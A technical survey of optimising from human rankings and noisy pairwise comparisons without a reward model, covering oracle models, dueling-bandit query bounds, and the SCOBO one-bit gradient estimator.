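# Optimising from ranked comparisons without a reward model

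## Optimising an objective that people can only rank

Optimisation from rankings means improving something when the only feedback is an order of preference among a few versions of it. For example, a person might rank six images, all generated from the same text prompt, from best to worst. The program that generated the images receives only this ranking, without scores or comments. It must use the ranking to produce better images, then collect a new ranking, and repeat until the person is satisfied. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023) built an interface of this kind in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*.

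The program adjusts different numbers in different problems. A diffusion image generator turns an array of random numbers step by step into a picture, so the program can leave the generator alone and change only that starting noise (576 numbers in the experiment of Tang and colleagues). In other problems, the program adjusts the weights of a policy, the rule by which a robot or other agent chooses its actions. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) presents algorithms that adjust such weights after people compare pairs of the agent's recorded runs. The program can also adjust the settings of a device. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had wearers of a powered hip exoskeleton try two settings and choose between them,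 for 20 rounds, to tune six parameters of the assisting torque. (Their method fits a statistical model of the wearer's taste, so it is an example of the task but not of the model-free methods.) *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) mentions a more familiar case, the fitting of prescription lenses, in which the patient repeatedly answers the question "better or worse?"

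One reason to ask people for comparisons instead of scores is that they are worse at scoring. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks with 100 people each, randomly assigning each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items was larger. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could assess both groups on the same measure. For distances between pairs of cities, the people who compared got 17% of the orderings wrong and took a median of 84 seconds, while those who estimated got 46% wrong and took 305 seconds. Comparing produced less error and took less time in all seven tasks, though the margin was sometimes small (29% against 31% error for rating advertising taglines, where there was no right answer and "error" meant disagreement). Measuring the accuracy of orderings favours the format that asks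 for them, but it is the right measure here because a ranking-based optimiser uses only orderings.

### The objective and its gradient

The list x contains the d adjustable numbers, and the objective f(x) is how bad the judge considers the result. The aim is to minimise f. In fields that usually maximise a quantity, such as a robot's return, that quantity is −f.

The objective f is a black box because nobody can write down its formula. The optimiser can query f at chosen points but does not have its gradient. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of the d slopes of f at x, one for each adjustable number. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so a program that had it would repeatedly take a small step in the opposite direction, from x to x − η∇f(x). Zeroth-order optimisation works without gradients. It usually tries a nearby point x + hu, where u is a random direction and h a small distance,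 and estimates the slope along u from the difference f(x + hu) − f(x). A judge who only ranks the two points gives the sign of this difference but not its size.

What anyone can prove about such a search depends on the shape of f. A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes no faster than L times the distance travelled:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

When L is small, the slope at x is a good approximation of the slope at nearby points, which is why comparing nearby candidates gives information about the slope at x. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and strongly convex if it also curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic bowl.

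A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. Every stationary point of a convex function is a minimum, but this may not hold for a non-convex function. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) gives the example f(t) = t³, which has a stationary point at t = 0 even though every point to the left has a lower value. Objectives that involve a neural network are generally not convex, so theorems about them usually guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, which may not be the best image.

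### What the judge returns

Theorists model the judge as an oracle, a formal description of how the judge responds to a query from the optimiser. The value oracle returns the objective's value f(x), possibly with added random noise w of mean zero. The comparison oracle takes two candidates and returns the better one. Tang and colleagues define an (m,k)-ranking oracle, which takes m candidates and returns the best k in order. It reveals only that none of the remaining m − k beats the k-th, not how they rank among themselves. The comparison oracle is the (2,1) case, picking one favourite out of a hundred is (100,1), and a person who sorts all six images is a (6,6) oracle.

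Suppose five candidates have the following invented scores, lower being better. The column of logarithms comes into play in a moment.

| Candidate | f | ln f | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.61 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 2.20 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 1.10 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 1.39 | 3 |

A noiseless value oracle returns 5, 1, 9, 3 and 4 for points A to E, where lower is better. A comparison oracle shown A and D returns D. The (5,1) oracle returns B. The (5,2) oracle returns B then D and leaves A, C and E unsorted. The (5,5) oracle returns all five in order, as B, D, E, A, C.

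Replacing every score with its natural logarithm, which is a strictly increasing function, changes all five of the value oracle's answers and none of the others. The gaps between scores also change, and not in proportion. On the original scores, the step from A to C (4) is twice the step from B to D (2). On the logarithms, it is about half as large (0.59 against 1.10). Ranks therefore determine the order and the best candidate, but not how much better one candidate is than another or which of two improvements is bigger.

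### Rescaling the scores leaves the ranks alone

Scheinberg and Xiong prove that two functions give identical comparisons exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that any algorithm that uses only comparisons will then visit the same points on both, apart from differences due to its random draws. They give an example of three functions of the distance r from the origin that no number of comparisons can tell apart: r, which is convex; log(r + 1), which is not; and a splice of the two that jumps at r = 1. This is partly an advantage, because a comparison-only method that provably finds the minimum of a convex f also finds the minimum of every strictly increasing transformation of f, even if the result is not convex or continuous.

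Comparisons preserve the gradient's direction but not its length. If g = φ(f) for an increasing φ with positive slope, the chain rule gives ∇g = φ′(f)∇f, which has the same direction as ∇f but can have a different length. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) illustrate this with f and 2f in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*. Exact comparisons give the same answers for both functions, so no estimator can tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 2, however many answers it collects.

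A direction is enough to go downhill on a single objective, but not when several judges have different objectives and the aim is to do well on average. Chen and colleagues construct an example with one adjustable number z and two equally likely cost functions, which can be pictured as two people. In one world their costs are 3z and −z, which average to z, so z should go down. In the other their costs are z and −3z, which average to −z, so z should go up. The first person prefers a lower z in both worlds and the second a higher z, so every exact comparison has the same answer in either world. Exact comparisons therefore can't show which person cares three times as much, which determines the right direction for z.

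### Judges who make mistakes

People sometimes give wrong answers, more often when the candidates are close in quality. The standard model is a noisy comparison oracle, in which an increasing link function σ, with σ(0) = 1/2, converts the difference in quality between two candidates into the probability that the first is preferred.

P(the judge prefers x to y) = σ(f(y) − f(x))

The judge is equally likely to pick either of two candidates with equal scores, and almost certain to pick the higher-scoring one when the gap is wide. In the Bradley–Terry model the link is the logistic curve, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). In Thurstone's model, the judge perceives each score with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation s and picks the candidate that looks better. This gives σ(t) = Φ(t/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zhang and Ying explain that the Bradley–Terry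 model follows in the same way if the errors have a Gumbel distribution instead.

In practice, the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models give similar probabilities. With s = 1, the better candidate's chance of being preferred is 52.5% under Bradley–Terry and 52.8% under Thurstone for a gap of 0.1, 73% and 76% for a gap of 1, and 95% and 98% for a gap of 3.

Noise of this kind restores some of the information that exact ranks leave out. Under Bradley–Terry, the judge prefers B to D 88% of the time if the scores in the second column of the table are the true ones, but 75% of the time if their logarithms are. Both sets of scores give the same order but different frequencies, so an optimiser can estimate the gap between B and D by repeating the question. It can estimate the gap in absolute terms only if it knows the link function. Chen and colleagues show that doubling every score while halving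 the argument of the link leaves every probability unchanged, so with an unknown link the gaps can be estimated at best up to a common factor.

Some analyses assume less about the judge. Jamieson and colleagues require only that the answer be correct with probability at least

1/2 + min{δ₀, c·|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1)},

where δ₀ and c are positive constants and κ ≥ 1 describes how reliability fades as the candidates get closer. Normal errors in the Thurstone style correspond to κ = 2, where the judge's edge over a coin flip shrinks in proportion to the gap. With κ = 1 the judge keeps a fixed edge however similar the candidates are. An optimiser can then ask the same question many times and take the majority answer, and the number of repetitions grows roughly as the inverse square of the edge: a judge who is right 51% of the time needs on the order of a hundred times as many as one who is right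 60% of the time. All this presumes fresh, independent errors on every repetition. A person who misjudges a pair for some stable reason will go on misjudging it.

Errors in longer rankings are harder to describe because a ranking can be wrong in many ways, as Tang and colleagues note. In their simulations, they add normal noise to the scores before sorting them, which is Thurstone's model applied to m candidates at once.

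### How much one answer can carry

Without ties, a noiseless (m,k)-ranking oracle can return m!/(m − k)! different answers, so each answer carries at most log₂(m!/(m − k)!) bits of information.

| Query | Possible answers | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two (2,1) | 2 | 1 |
| Best two of five, in order (5,2) | 20 | 4.3 |
| Full order of five (5,5) | 120 | 6.9 |
| Full order of six (6,6) | 720 | 9.5 |
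| Best of a hundred (100,1) | 100 | 6.6 |

Choosing a favourite from a hundred images thus yields slightly less information than sorting five, though the judge has twenty times as many images to look at. Sorting five images settles ten pairs but yields fewer than ten bits, because the pairs are not independent. If B beats D and D beats E, then B also beats E.

These are upper limits, which an answer reaches only if all possible answers were equally likely beforehand, and some of the information in it may not be useful. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives a class of functions, each hiding a string of bits, for which ranking t samples reveals at most t − 1 bits of the string, although the number of possible orders would suggest about t log t bits.

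Still, one ranking can reveal more than separate comparisons of the same candidates. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, work through a case with two adjustable numbers and four candidates, one step right, left, up and down from the current point. Let g₁ and g₂ be the horizontal and vertical slopes, and suppose that the rest of f is curvature that affects opposite candidates equally. Comparing right with left gives the sign of g₁, and comparing up with down gives the sign of g₂. That is two bits. Now suppose the judge ranks all four, and the order from best to worst is down, left, right, up. Write e for the unknown difference between the vertical and the horizontal curvature terms. Then

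up is worse than right: g₂ − g₁ + e > 0

down is better than left: −g₂ + g₁ + e < 0

Subtracting the second line from the first removes e and leaves g₂ > g₁, so f is steeper vertically than horizontally. Neither sign shows this, and deriving it requires no estimate of the curvature.

### Reward models and notation

To improve an AI system using human preferences, developers usually fit a reward model to recorded preferences and then optimise against it. A reward model is a learned function that gives any output a score. Direct search from rankings doesn't use one. It turns each ranking into a direction in which to move x, and people then rank new candidates.

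In each round of such a search, the optimiser usually places m candidates around the current point x at a spacing set by h and gets a ranking of the best k. It uses that ranking to compute an estimate ĝ of the uphill direction, then moves to x − ηĝ, where η is the step size.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | objective, always minimised |
| d | dimension, the number of adjustable parameters |
| m | candidates shown to the judge in one query |
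| k | how many of the best the judge returns in order |
| h | search radius, how far candidates lie from the current point |
| η | step size |
| L | smoothness constant |

The original papers use different letters. Tang and colleagues and Zhang and Ying write μ for the search radius, while Jamieson and colleagues use μ for the constant c in their reliability condition and n for the dimension in their bounds. The radius h is also the only quantity in the table limited by what people can perceive. A small h is better for smoothness because the slope barely changes between candidates, but Tang and colleagues advise keeping it large enough for people to see the difference between the candidates they are ranking.

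## Noisy paired comparisons: the 2012 query bounds

A web search engine ranks pages by a weighted sum of their scores on hundreds of features. The right weights depend on what users find useful, which the engine can infer from clicks, since users don't grade the results. It can mix the results of two versions of itself into one list, and the clicks then indicate which version the user preferred. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) turned these comparisons, or duels, into an optimisation method. In 2012, Jamieson and colleagues worked out the minimum number of comparisons that any method of this kind needs.

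### Duels with a random neighbour

Yue and Joachims call their method dueling bandit gradient descent. ("Bandit" is the usual name for problems in which a program learns only about the options it tries.) The method keeps one current setting x and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random direction u of length 1.
2. Have a user compare x with the neighbour x + hu.
3. If the neighbour wins, move to x + ηu. If it loses, stay at x.

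A single win is weak evidence, since about half of all directions lead downhill anyway and the user may err. But the neighbour wins more often in good directions than in bad ones, so over many rounds the steps lean the right way. Let p(y) be the chance that y beats the current setting, and p̂ the same function averaged over a ball of radius h. Yue and Joachims show that, away from the edge of the permitted region, the average step is

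η · (h/d) · ∇p̂(x).

The method therefore climbs the slope of the win probability without measuring that probability. The factor 1/d reflects the progress lost by choosing directions at random, because with many parameters a random direction is nearly at right angles to the slope.

Live users have to put up with every setting the method tries, so Yue and Joachims charge for all of them. Their measure is regret. If x* is the best setting and round t compares x_t with x_t′, the regret after T rounds is the sum over all rounds of

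[P(x* beats x_t) − 1/2] + [P(x* beats x_t′) − 1/2].

With h proportional to T^(−1/4) and η to T^(−1/2), the expected regret is at most 2λT^(3/4)·√(26RdL′), where R is the radius of the permitted region, L′ limits how fast the win probability can change, and λ approaches 1 as T grows. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons. The proof requires a strictly convex f and a smooth link function whose only inflection point is at zero.

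### A judge whose reliability fades

Jamieson and colleagues do not require a link function, only the minimum accuracy already introduced:

1/2 + min{δ₀, c·|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1)}.

The judge's advantage over a coin flip is constant if κ = 1, shrinks in proportion to the gap in f if κ = 2, and shrinks with the square of the gap if κ = 3. The constant c scales this advantage, so a judge with a large c can detect small differences in f. The cap δ₀ limits the advantage the condition requires when the gap is wide. A judge with δ₀ = 0.3 may still be wrong a fifth of the time even when one candidate is far better.

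Normal errors give κ = 2 because the judge's edge grows almost in proportion to the gap when the gap is small. In Thurstone's model the judge is right with probability Φ(gap/(s√2)), so the edge is the area under the bell curve between 0 and gap/(s√2), and the curve is nearly flat around 0. Within one standard deviation of its centre, the curve is at least 1/√(2πe) ≈ 0.242 high. The edge is therefore at least 0.171·gap/s until this bound reaches 0.242, so the condition holds with κ = 2, c = 0.171/s and δ₀ = 0.242.

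The logistic link of the Bradley–Terry model also has a positive, finite slope at zero, so it gives κ = 2. κ falls between 1 and 2 only if the error distribution has a sharp spike at zero, as with a judge who is usually almost exactly right but occasionally far off. A κ above 2 describes a judge who can barely detect small differences.

### The price of a close call

With κ = 2, a gap ten times smaller means an edge ten times smaller and therefore, by the inverse-square rule for repetitions, about a hundred times as many questions. For a judge with normal errors and s = 1, the figures are:

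| Gap in f | One answer is right | Questions for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | about 850 |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | about 85,000 |

At ten seconds a question, these take a minute and a half, two and a half hours, and nearly ten days without a break.

An optimiser eventually has to compare candidates with nearly equal values, because a smooth objective flattens out near its minimum. If the objective is bowl-shaped, nearby candidates at a distance r from the minimum differ in value by order r². Halving the distance makes these gaps four times smaller, so each reliable comparison takes sixteen times as many queries.

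### Coordinate descent by repeated questions

The algorithm of Jamieson and colleagues picks one of the d coordinates at random, finds the lowest point along it, moves there, and repeats. If the judge makes no errors, the algorithm searches each line by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the minimum. Say this interval runs from a to b, and m is its midpoint.

- Compare m with the point halfway between m and b. If that point is better, the minimum can't lie to the left of m, so keep the stretch from m to b.
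- Otherwise compare m with the point halfway between a and m. If that point is better, keep the stretch from a to m.
- If m beats both, keep the middle half.

Halving the interval takes at most two comparisons. To find the initial endpoints a and b, the algorithm doubles its step outwards until the candidates stop improving.

When the judge can err, the algorithm repeats each question in batches of growing size until one candidate's lead is too large to attribute to chance. If the judge's edge on that question is e and the permitted failure probability is q, the process takes about ln(2/q)/(4e²) answers, times a logarithmic factor. The algorithm doesn't need to know e or κ beforehand, because it decides when to stop from the lead it observes.

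Two points on opposite sides of a valley can be equally good, and then repeating the comparison never settles which is better. Jamieson and colleagues therefore run two comparisons side by side, m against a point one third of the way to b and m against a point two thirds of the way, and act on whichever settles first. A strongly convex function can't have the same value at three equally spaced points, so in at least one comparison the values of f differ enough to settle it. That difference is at least τr²/18, where τ is the curvature of the quadratic bowl that fits under f and r is the accuracy wanted along the line.

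Each line search multiplies the expected excess f(x) − f(x*) by at most 1 − τ/(4dL), apart from a small error because the search is inexact, so the number of searches is proportional to d times the logarithm of the improvement wanted. To end within ε of the minimum, each search must resolve gaps of order ε/d, which takes about (d/ε)^(2(κ−1)) repetitions. Multiplying this by the number of searches gives a total of about d·(d/ε)^(2(κ−1)) comparisons, or d³/ε² when κ = 2.

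### What no method can beat

Jamieson and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which hold for every algorithm. The table gives the error f(x) − f(x*) after T comparisons on strongly convex, L-smooth functions. It leaves out constant factors and, in the last column, logarithms. The letter a stands for a positive constant, which may differ between the two places it appears.

| Judge | Error no method can beat | Error of coordinate descent |
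|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | exp(−aT/d) | exp(−a√(T/d)) |
| κ > 1 | (d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))) | d·(d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))) |
| κ = 2 | √(d/T) | √(d³/T) |

If the judge's accuracy exceeds chance by a fixed amount, the error can shrink exponentially with the number of comparisons, because a reliable answer takes the same number of comparisons however close the candidates are. With κ > 1, cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the number of comparisons by 10^(2(κ−1)), which is 10 for κ = 1.5, 100 for κ = 2 and 10,000 for κ = 3.

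The proof of the lower bound for κ > 1 constructs many functions with different minima and shows that the answers hardly distinguish them. Each function is a quadratic f(x) = (τ/2)‖x − v‖² whose minimum v is a corner of a small cube with side length 2b. At least 2^(d/8) of the 2^d corners can be chosen so that any two differ in at least d/8 coordinates. An optimiser that gets close enough to the minimum identifies the corner, and identifying one of 2^(d/8) corners requires information of order d.

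The judge supplies that information very slowly. Inside the cube, the bowls for two different corners never differ by more than g = 2τdb², so the judge's answers have nearly the same probabilities whichever corner is the true one. The edge is at most of order c·g^(κ−1), and an answer with edge e gives information of order e², so T answers supply at most about T·c²·g^(2(κ−1)). If this total is well below d, the optimiser will often settle near the wrong corner, with an error of order g. Setting the total equal to d and solving for g gives an error of order (d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))), the bound in the table.

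For κ = 1, an answer's edge over a coin flip doesn't shrink with the cube, so shrinking the cube would not help the proof. Jamieson and colleagues instead use a fine grid of possible minima. Each answer gives at most a constant amount of information, so T answers can distinguish at most about e^(aT) grid points, which gives the exponential bound.

### Comparisons against noisy values

Jamieson and colleagues applied the same argument to a value oracle whose noise has standard deviation s. No method can get its error below order √(ds²/T), which has the same exponent of T as the bound for comparisons with κ = 2. A program that receives noisy values can subtract two of them, keep only the sign, and run the comparison algorithm, which brings the error down to √(d³s²/T). Using only the signs therefore leaves the dependence on T unchanged and increases the error by at most a factor of d.

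Close to the minimum, the noise is much larger than the differences in function value, so a program has to average many observations whether they are numbers or votes. For normal errors of known size and a gap that is small beside them, 157 votes estimate the gap about as accurately as 100 numerical differences (the ratio is π/2). An earlier simulation by Yue and Joachims on 50-dimensional test functions is consistent with this. Their method, which saw a single random outcome in each round, behaved very similarly to one that received the exact win probability.

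Lacking gradients increases the number of queries needed more than having comparisons instead of function values does. With noisy gradients of a strongly convex function, the error falls as 1/T after T queries, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many queries. With noisy function values or comparisons, the same reduction takes a hundred times as many.

The 2012 bounds left a gap of a factor of d. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, soon narrowed it by proving that the best possible error from noisy values on strongly convex, smooth functions is of order √(d²/T). Two noisy values are enough to simulate one comparison with normal errors, so comparisons with such errors can't do better. This leaves a factor of √d between the lower bound and the upper bound for the coordinate-descent algorithm.

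Shamir also found a weakness in the earlier lower bound. The cube in the proof shrinks as T grows, so each larger budget has a different worst case on a smaller region. On a region of fixed size, noisy values of a purely quadratic function allow an error of order d²/T, which falls as fast in T as with gradients. This is because a program can query such a function far from x, where the noise matters less, without distorting its estimate of the slope. Fixing the region doesn't give this faster rate for strongly convex functions in general, for which Shamir's rate of √(d²/T) is sharp.

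### One answer per step

Later work mostly stopped repeating comparisons and returned to the 2009 scheme, in which the optimiser makes each comparison once, takes a small step, and lets the errors average out over many steps.

Kumagai (2017), in *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*, reduced the regret from T^(3/4) to √(T log T) under stronger assumptions. The function f must be strongly convex and smooth, and the link must be three times differentiable, with a slope that stays positive and never increases away from zero. The neighbour comes from an ellipsoid that always fits inside the permitted region, so the judge never has to assess a forbidden setting. The line search of Jamieson and colleagues assumes that every setting is allowed. Kumagai also shows that, under these assumptions, low regret and low final error are equivalent, though the two communities had measured them separately.

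Two later papers considered other links and functions that are not strongly convex. *Dueling Convex Optimization* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) studied the case in which the answer depends only on which value is lower. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) then allowed any link that rises from zero at least as fast as some power p of the gap, where p plays the role of κ − 1. Its method has the judge compare x + hu with x − hu and moves a fixed distance η towards the winner. On average the step points down the gradient, with an average length proportional to ‖∇f‖^p. With p = 1 the average step is that of ordinary gradient descent. With larger p the steps lose their downhill bias faster as the slope flattens, so the method needs more queries. The query count is of order ε^(−4p) for smooth convex functions and ε^(−2p) for strongly convex ones.

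Line search would fail on merely convex functions because they can have long flat stretches where every comparison is equally likely to go either way. Saha and colleagues avoid line search, but for these functions they guarantee only that some setting visited along the way has an expected error of at most ε, without identifying which one. Tuning their method also requires p and two constants of the link, but not the whole curve. For strongly convex functions, the query count is still of order d^(2p+1)/ε^(2p), or d³/ε² at p = 1, so it scales no better with dimension than line search does.

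Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, made the connection to gradient methods into a general recipe. Write o = +1 if the judge prefers x + hu and o = −1 if the judge prefers x − hu. The recipe feeds the estimate

ĝ = −(d/(2γh)) · o · u

into any standard gradient method. The number γ is the slope at zero of the curve that turns a gap in f into the average answer, and the optimiser must know it. (It is 1/2 for the Bradley–Terry model.) With ten parameters and h = 0.1, every such estimate has length 100, whether the true gradient has length 1 or 0.01. Only the average over many answers comes near the truth, and even the average is off by an amount proportional to h, because the link is curved.

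The randomness of the estimates adds about √T/h to the regret bound, and their bias, together with the loss from trying settings a distance h away, adds about hT. Choosing h = T^(−1/4) makes the two terms equal and gives T^(3/4), the same rate as Yue and Joachims. But Lu and colleagues measure regret by the objective itself, whereas Yue and Joachims measured it by lost duels. Lu and colleagues also let f change from round to round. If the best setting drifts a total distance P through a region of diameter D, the bound grows by a factor of √(1 + P/D). This is useful when a judge's taste shifts during the session, as long as the shifts don't depend on the optimiser's random choices.

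The next table puts the results on one scale for a judge with the Bradley–Terry link, ignoring logarithmic factors. "Error" means average regret for Yue and Joachims, Kumagai, and Lu and colleagues, and final error for the others.

| Work | Assumed shape of f | Growth in comparisons to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and Joachims | strictly convex | 16 times |
| Jamieson and colleagues | strongly convex and smooth | 4 times |
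| Kumagai | strongly convex and smooth | 4 times |
| Saha and colleagues | convex and smooth | 8 times |
| Saha and colleagues | strongly convex and smooth | 4 times |
| Lu and colleagues | convex | 16 times |
| Lu and colleagues | strongly convex, or convex and smooth | 8 times |
| Lu and colleagues | strongly convex and smooth | 4 times |

### What convexity buys

Every row of that table assumes convexity, which lets a local comparison rule out a whole region. If the point to the right of m is better than m, a convex function can't have its minimum to the left, so the line search can discard that side. Human preferences may not be convex. Someone may like iced tea, like hot tea even more, and dislike lukewarm tea. A search over temperature that starts at the cold end will settle on iced tea and miss the better minimum at the hot end. Rescaling the scores can't fix this, because an increasing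 transformation leaves both minima where they were.

*Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows how many more comparisons the search needs without convexity. It assumes only that f can't change faster than a fixed rate. Its algorithm divides the permitted region into cubes, has the judge compare random points from each cube with one common reference point, and discards the cubes that do badly. The common reference is necessary because win rates against different opponents aren't comparable.

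The regret of this algorithm grows as T^((z+1)/(z+2)), up to logarithms. Here z measures the size of the set of nearly optimal settings, in the sense that covering all settings within ε of the best takes about ε^(−z) balls of radius ε. Halving the average regret takes 2^(z+2) times as many comparisons. For a single rounded optimum in d dimensions, z is d/2, so the factor would be 32 for the exoskeleton's six parameters and 2^290 for the 576 numbers in the image generator's starting noise. Sharma and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for a linear link, so no algorithm can improve the exponent for this class of problems as a whole. This is why methods for large non-convex problems aim only to find a stationary point.

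A method may still do well on an objective that violates its assumptions. Yue and Joachims tested theirs on web search data with 367 features per page, simulating users whose preferences followed a standard 0-to-1 score for the quality of the top ten results. That score jumps whenever two pages swap places, and even smoothed versions of it have local optima. After ten million comparisons the method reached a score of 0.596, compared with 0.612 for a standard supervised method that learned directly from experts' relevance labels. A search engine can collect ten million comparisons from its users, but a single person judging images can't supply nearly that many.

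## Recovering a direction from yes-or-no answers

The later methods above mostly use one comparison per step and let the mistakes average out over many steps. An optimiser can instead stay at x, compare it with many nearby points, and work out which way is uphill before moving. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called SCOBO (sparsity-aware comparison-based optimisation), which first appeared in 2020.

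### Each answer rules out half the directions

Draw a random direction z of length 1 and have the judge compare x with x + hz. If g is the gradient at x, then

f(x + hz) − f(x) = h·zᵀg + ½h²q.

The inner product zᵀg is positive if z and the gradient g are less than 90° apart and negative if they are more. The curvature of f along z, q, is at most L in size. Halving h halves the zᵀg term but quarters the q term, so for small h the answer gives the sign of zᵀg. Let y = +1 if x + hz is worse than x, and y = −1 if it is better. The gradient then lies within 90° of yz.

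Suppose there are two adjustable numbers and the gradient points 35° anticlockwise from east. The optimiser isn't given this direction and makes four yes-or-no queries.

| Direction z | x + hz is | So the gradient lies between | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | worse | −90° and 90° | −90° to 90° |
| 90° | worse | 0° and 180° | 0° to 90° |
| 135° | better | −135° and 45° | 0° to 45° |
| 110° | worse | 20° and 200° | 20° to 45° |

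Four yes-or-no answers narrow the gradient down to a wedge 25° wide. The wedge starts at the origin and has no outer edge, so it contains vectors of every length. More questions only make it narrower, which is why such answers give the gradient's direction but not its length.

As the dimension grows, h has to be smaller. In d dimensions, zᵀg is typically about ‖g‖/√d in size, so h must stay below about 2‖g‖/(L√d) for the first term to outweigh the second. With 500 parameters and ‖g‖ = L, this limit is about 0.09, and it shrinks with the gradient as the search nears the minimum.

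### Counting votes

Intersecting half-planes fails as soon as the judge makes a mistake. If the third answer had been wrong, the remaining wedge would run from 45° to 90°, and no later answer could bring 35° back. Cai and colleagues therefore turn to one-bit compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs an unknown vector from the signs of its inner products with known vectors. Their estimate ĝ is the vector g that solves

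maximise Σ yᵢzᵢᵀg subject to ‖g‖₂ ≤ 1 and ‖g‖₁ ≤ √s.

Here ‖g‖₂ is the ordinary length of g, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Without the limit on ‖g‖₁, the solution would be the sum of the yᵢzᵢ, rescaled to length 1. Each answer is then a vote for z or −z. The parts of the votes along the gradient add up, while the parts at right angles to it cancel on average. In the example, the sum points at 42°, which is 7° from the gradient. A wrong answer adds one vote in the wrong direction but does not permanently rule out any direction.

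The limit on ‖g‖₁ removes noise. In effect, the solution shrinks every entry of the summed votes towards zero by the same amount, sets the small ones to exactly zero, and rescales the rest. This helps if only a few entries of the gradient matter, because all the other entries of the sum contain random noise.

### What s measures

The number s comes from the assumption that ‖∇f(x)‖₁ ≤ √s·‖∇f(x)‖₂ at every x. A gradient with s non-zero entries satisfies this, so s is roughly the number of parameters that matter at any one point. The other entries need not be exactly zero. If the entries are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the condition holds with s = 3, however many there are. If all d entries are equal, s must be d, and if they look like independent normal draws, s must be about 0.64d.

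To get within ρ of the true unit direction, the estimator needs a number of comparisons of order

ρ⁻⁴ · δ₀⁻² · s·log(2d/s),

where the judge is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ₀. The dimension appears only inside the logarithm, because the estimator mainly has to work out which few of the d entries matter, and listing s entries out of d takes about s·log(d/s) bits. With d = 500 and s = 20, the last factor is 78, compared with 347 for s = d. With a million parameters of which 1,000 matter, it is about 90 times smaller than without sparsity.

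SCOBO then moves from x to x − ηĝ. Since ĝ always has length 1, the steps don't shrink near the minimum, and the search ends up hovering around it with an error in f of order η². Reaching an error of ε thus requires η of order √ε. Cai and colleagues bound the number of steps by order η⁻³, or ε^(−3/2), which gives a total of

Õ(s · ε^(−3/2) · δ₀^(−2)) comparisons,

where the tilde hides logarithms, including log d. The theorem holds with high probability and assumes that

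- f is convex and L-smooth, and rises from its set of minima at least as fast as (ν/2) times the squared distance;
- the gradient satisfies the sparsity condition everywhere;
- the judge's edge δ₀ doesn't shrink for close candidates (κ = 1 in the earlier notation).

The exponent of ε is higher than it needs to be. By the proof's central inequality, each step brings x closer to the minimum by a fixed fraction of η until the distance is a fixed multiple of η, so the number of steps is of order 1/η, or ε^(−1/2). The constants are a more serious problem, because the proof requires ρ < ν/(2L). If L/ν is 10, ρ must be below 0.05 and ρ⁻⁴ is more than 160,000.

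The bound is consistent with the 2012 result that comparisons must grow at least linearly with d, because that result concerns strongly convex functions, and no smooth strongly convex function meets the sparsity condition with s < d. If f is smooth and strongly convex, then for any vector c, the function f(x) − cᵀx is also strongly convex and so has a minimum, where ∇f = c. The gradient of f therefore takes every possible value, including vectors with d equal nonzero entries. Cai and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming only that f grows away from its set of minima, which lets f be flat in directions that don't matter.

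### Benchmarks and simulated robots

Cai and colleagues tested SCOBO on two functions of 500 parameters with s = 20. One function always depends on the same 20 parameters. The other is the sum of squares of the 20 largest entries, so the relevant parameters change during the search. For each function, they simulated one judge who is right 80% of the time and another who is less reliable near ties (κ = 1.5). SCOBO used about 1,560 comparisons per step.

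Cai and colleagues compared SCOBO with the coordinate descent of 2012 and with SignOPT, a 2019 method for finding small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. SCOBO reached the most accurate solutions in all four cases. SignOPT was slightly faster at first when the relevant parameters stayed fixed, but failed when they changed. Coordinate descent did reasonably well with the judge whose reliability fades and failed with the one who errs 20% of the time. This failure is weak evidence against the 2012 algorithm, because the tested version asked each question only once. Cai and colleagues argue that repeating questions would multiply the number asked without improving the search direction.

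A line search made SCOBO much faster. It keeps doubling the step while a batch of 40 votes favours the longer one, which partly makes up for not knowing the gradient's length.

They also trained policies for three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with a simulated judge (κ = 2) comparing runs.

| Robot | Policy weights | s | Comparisons per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 16 | 5 | 10 |
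| Reacher | 22 | 16 | 26 |
| HalfCheetah | 102 | 50 | 100 |

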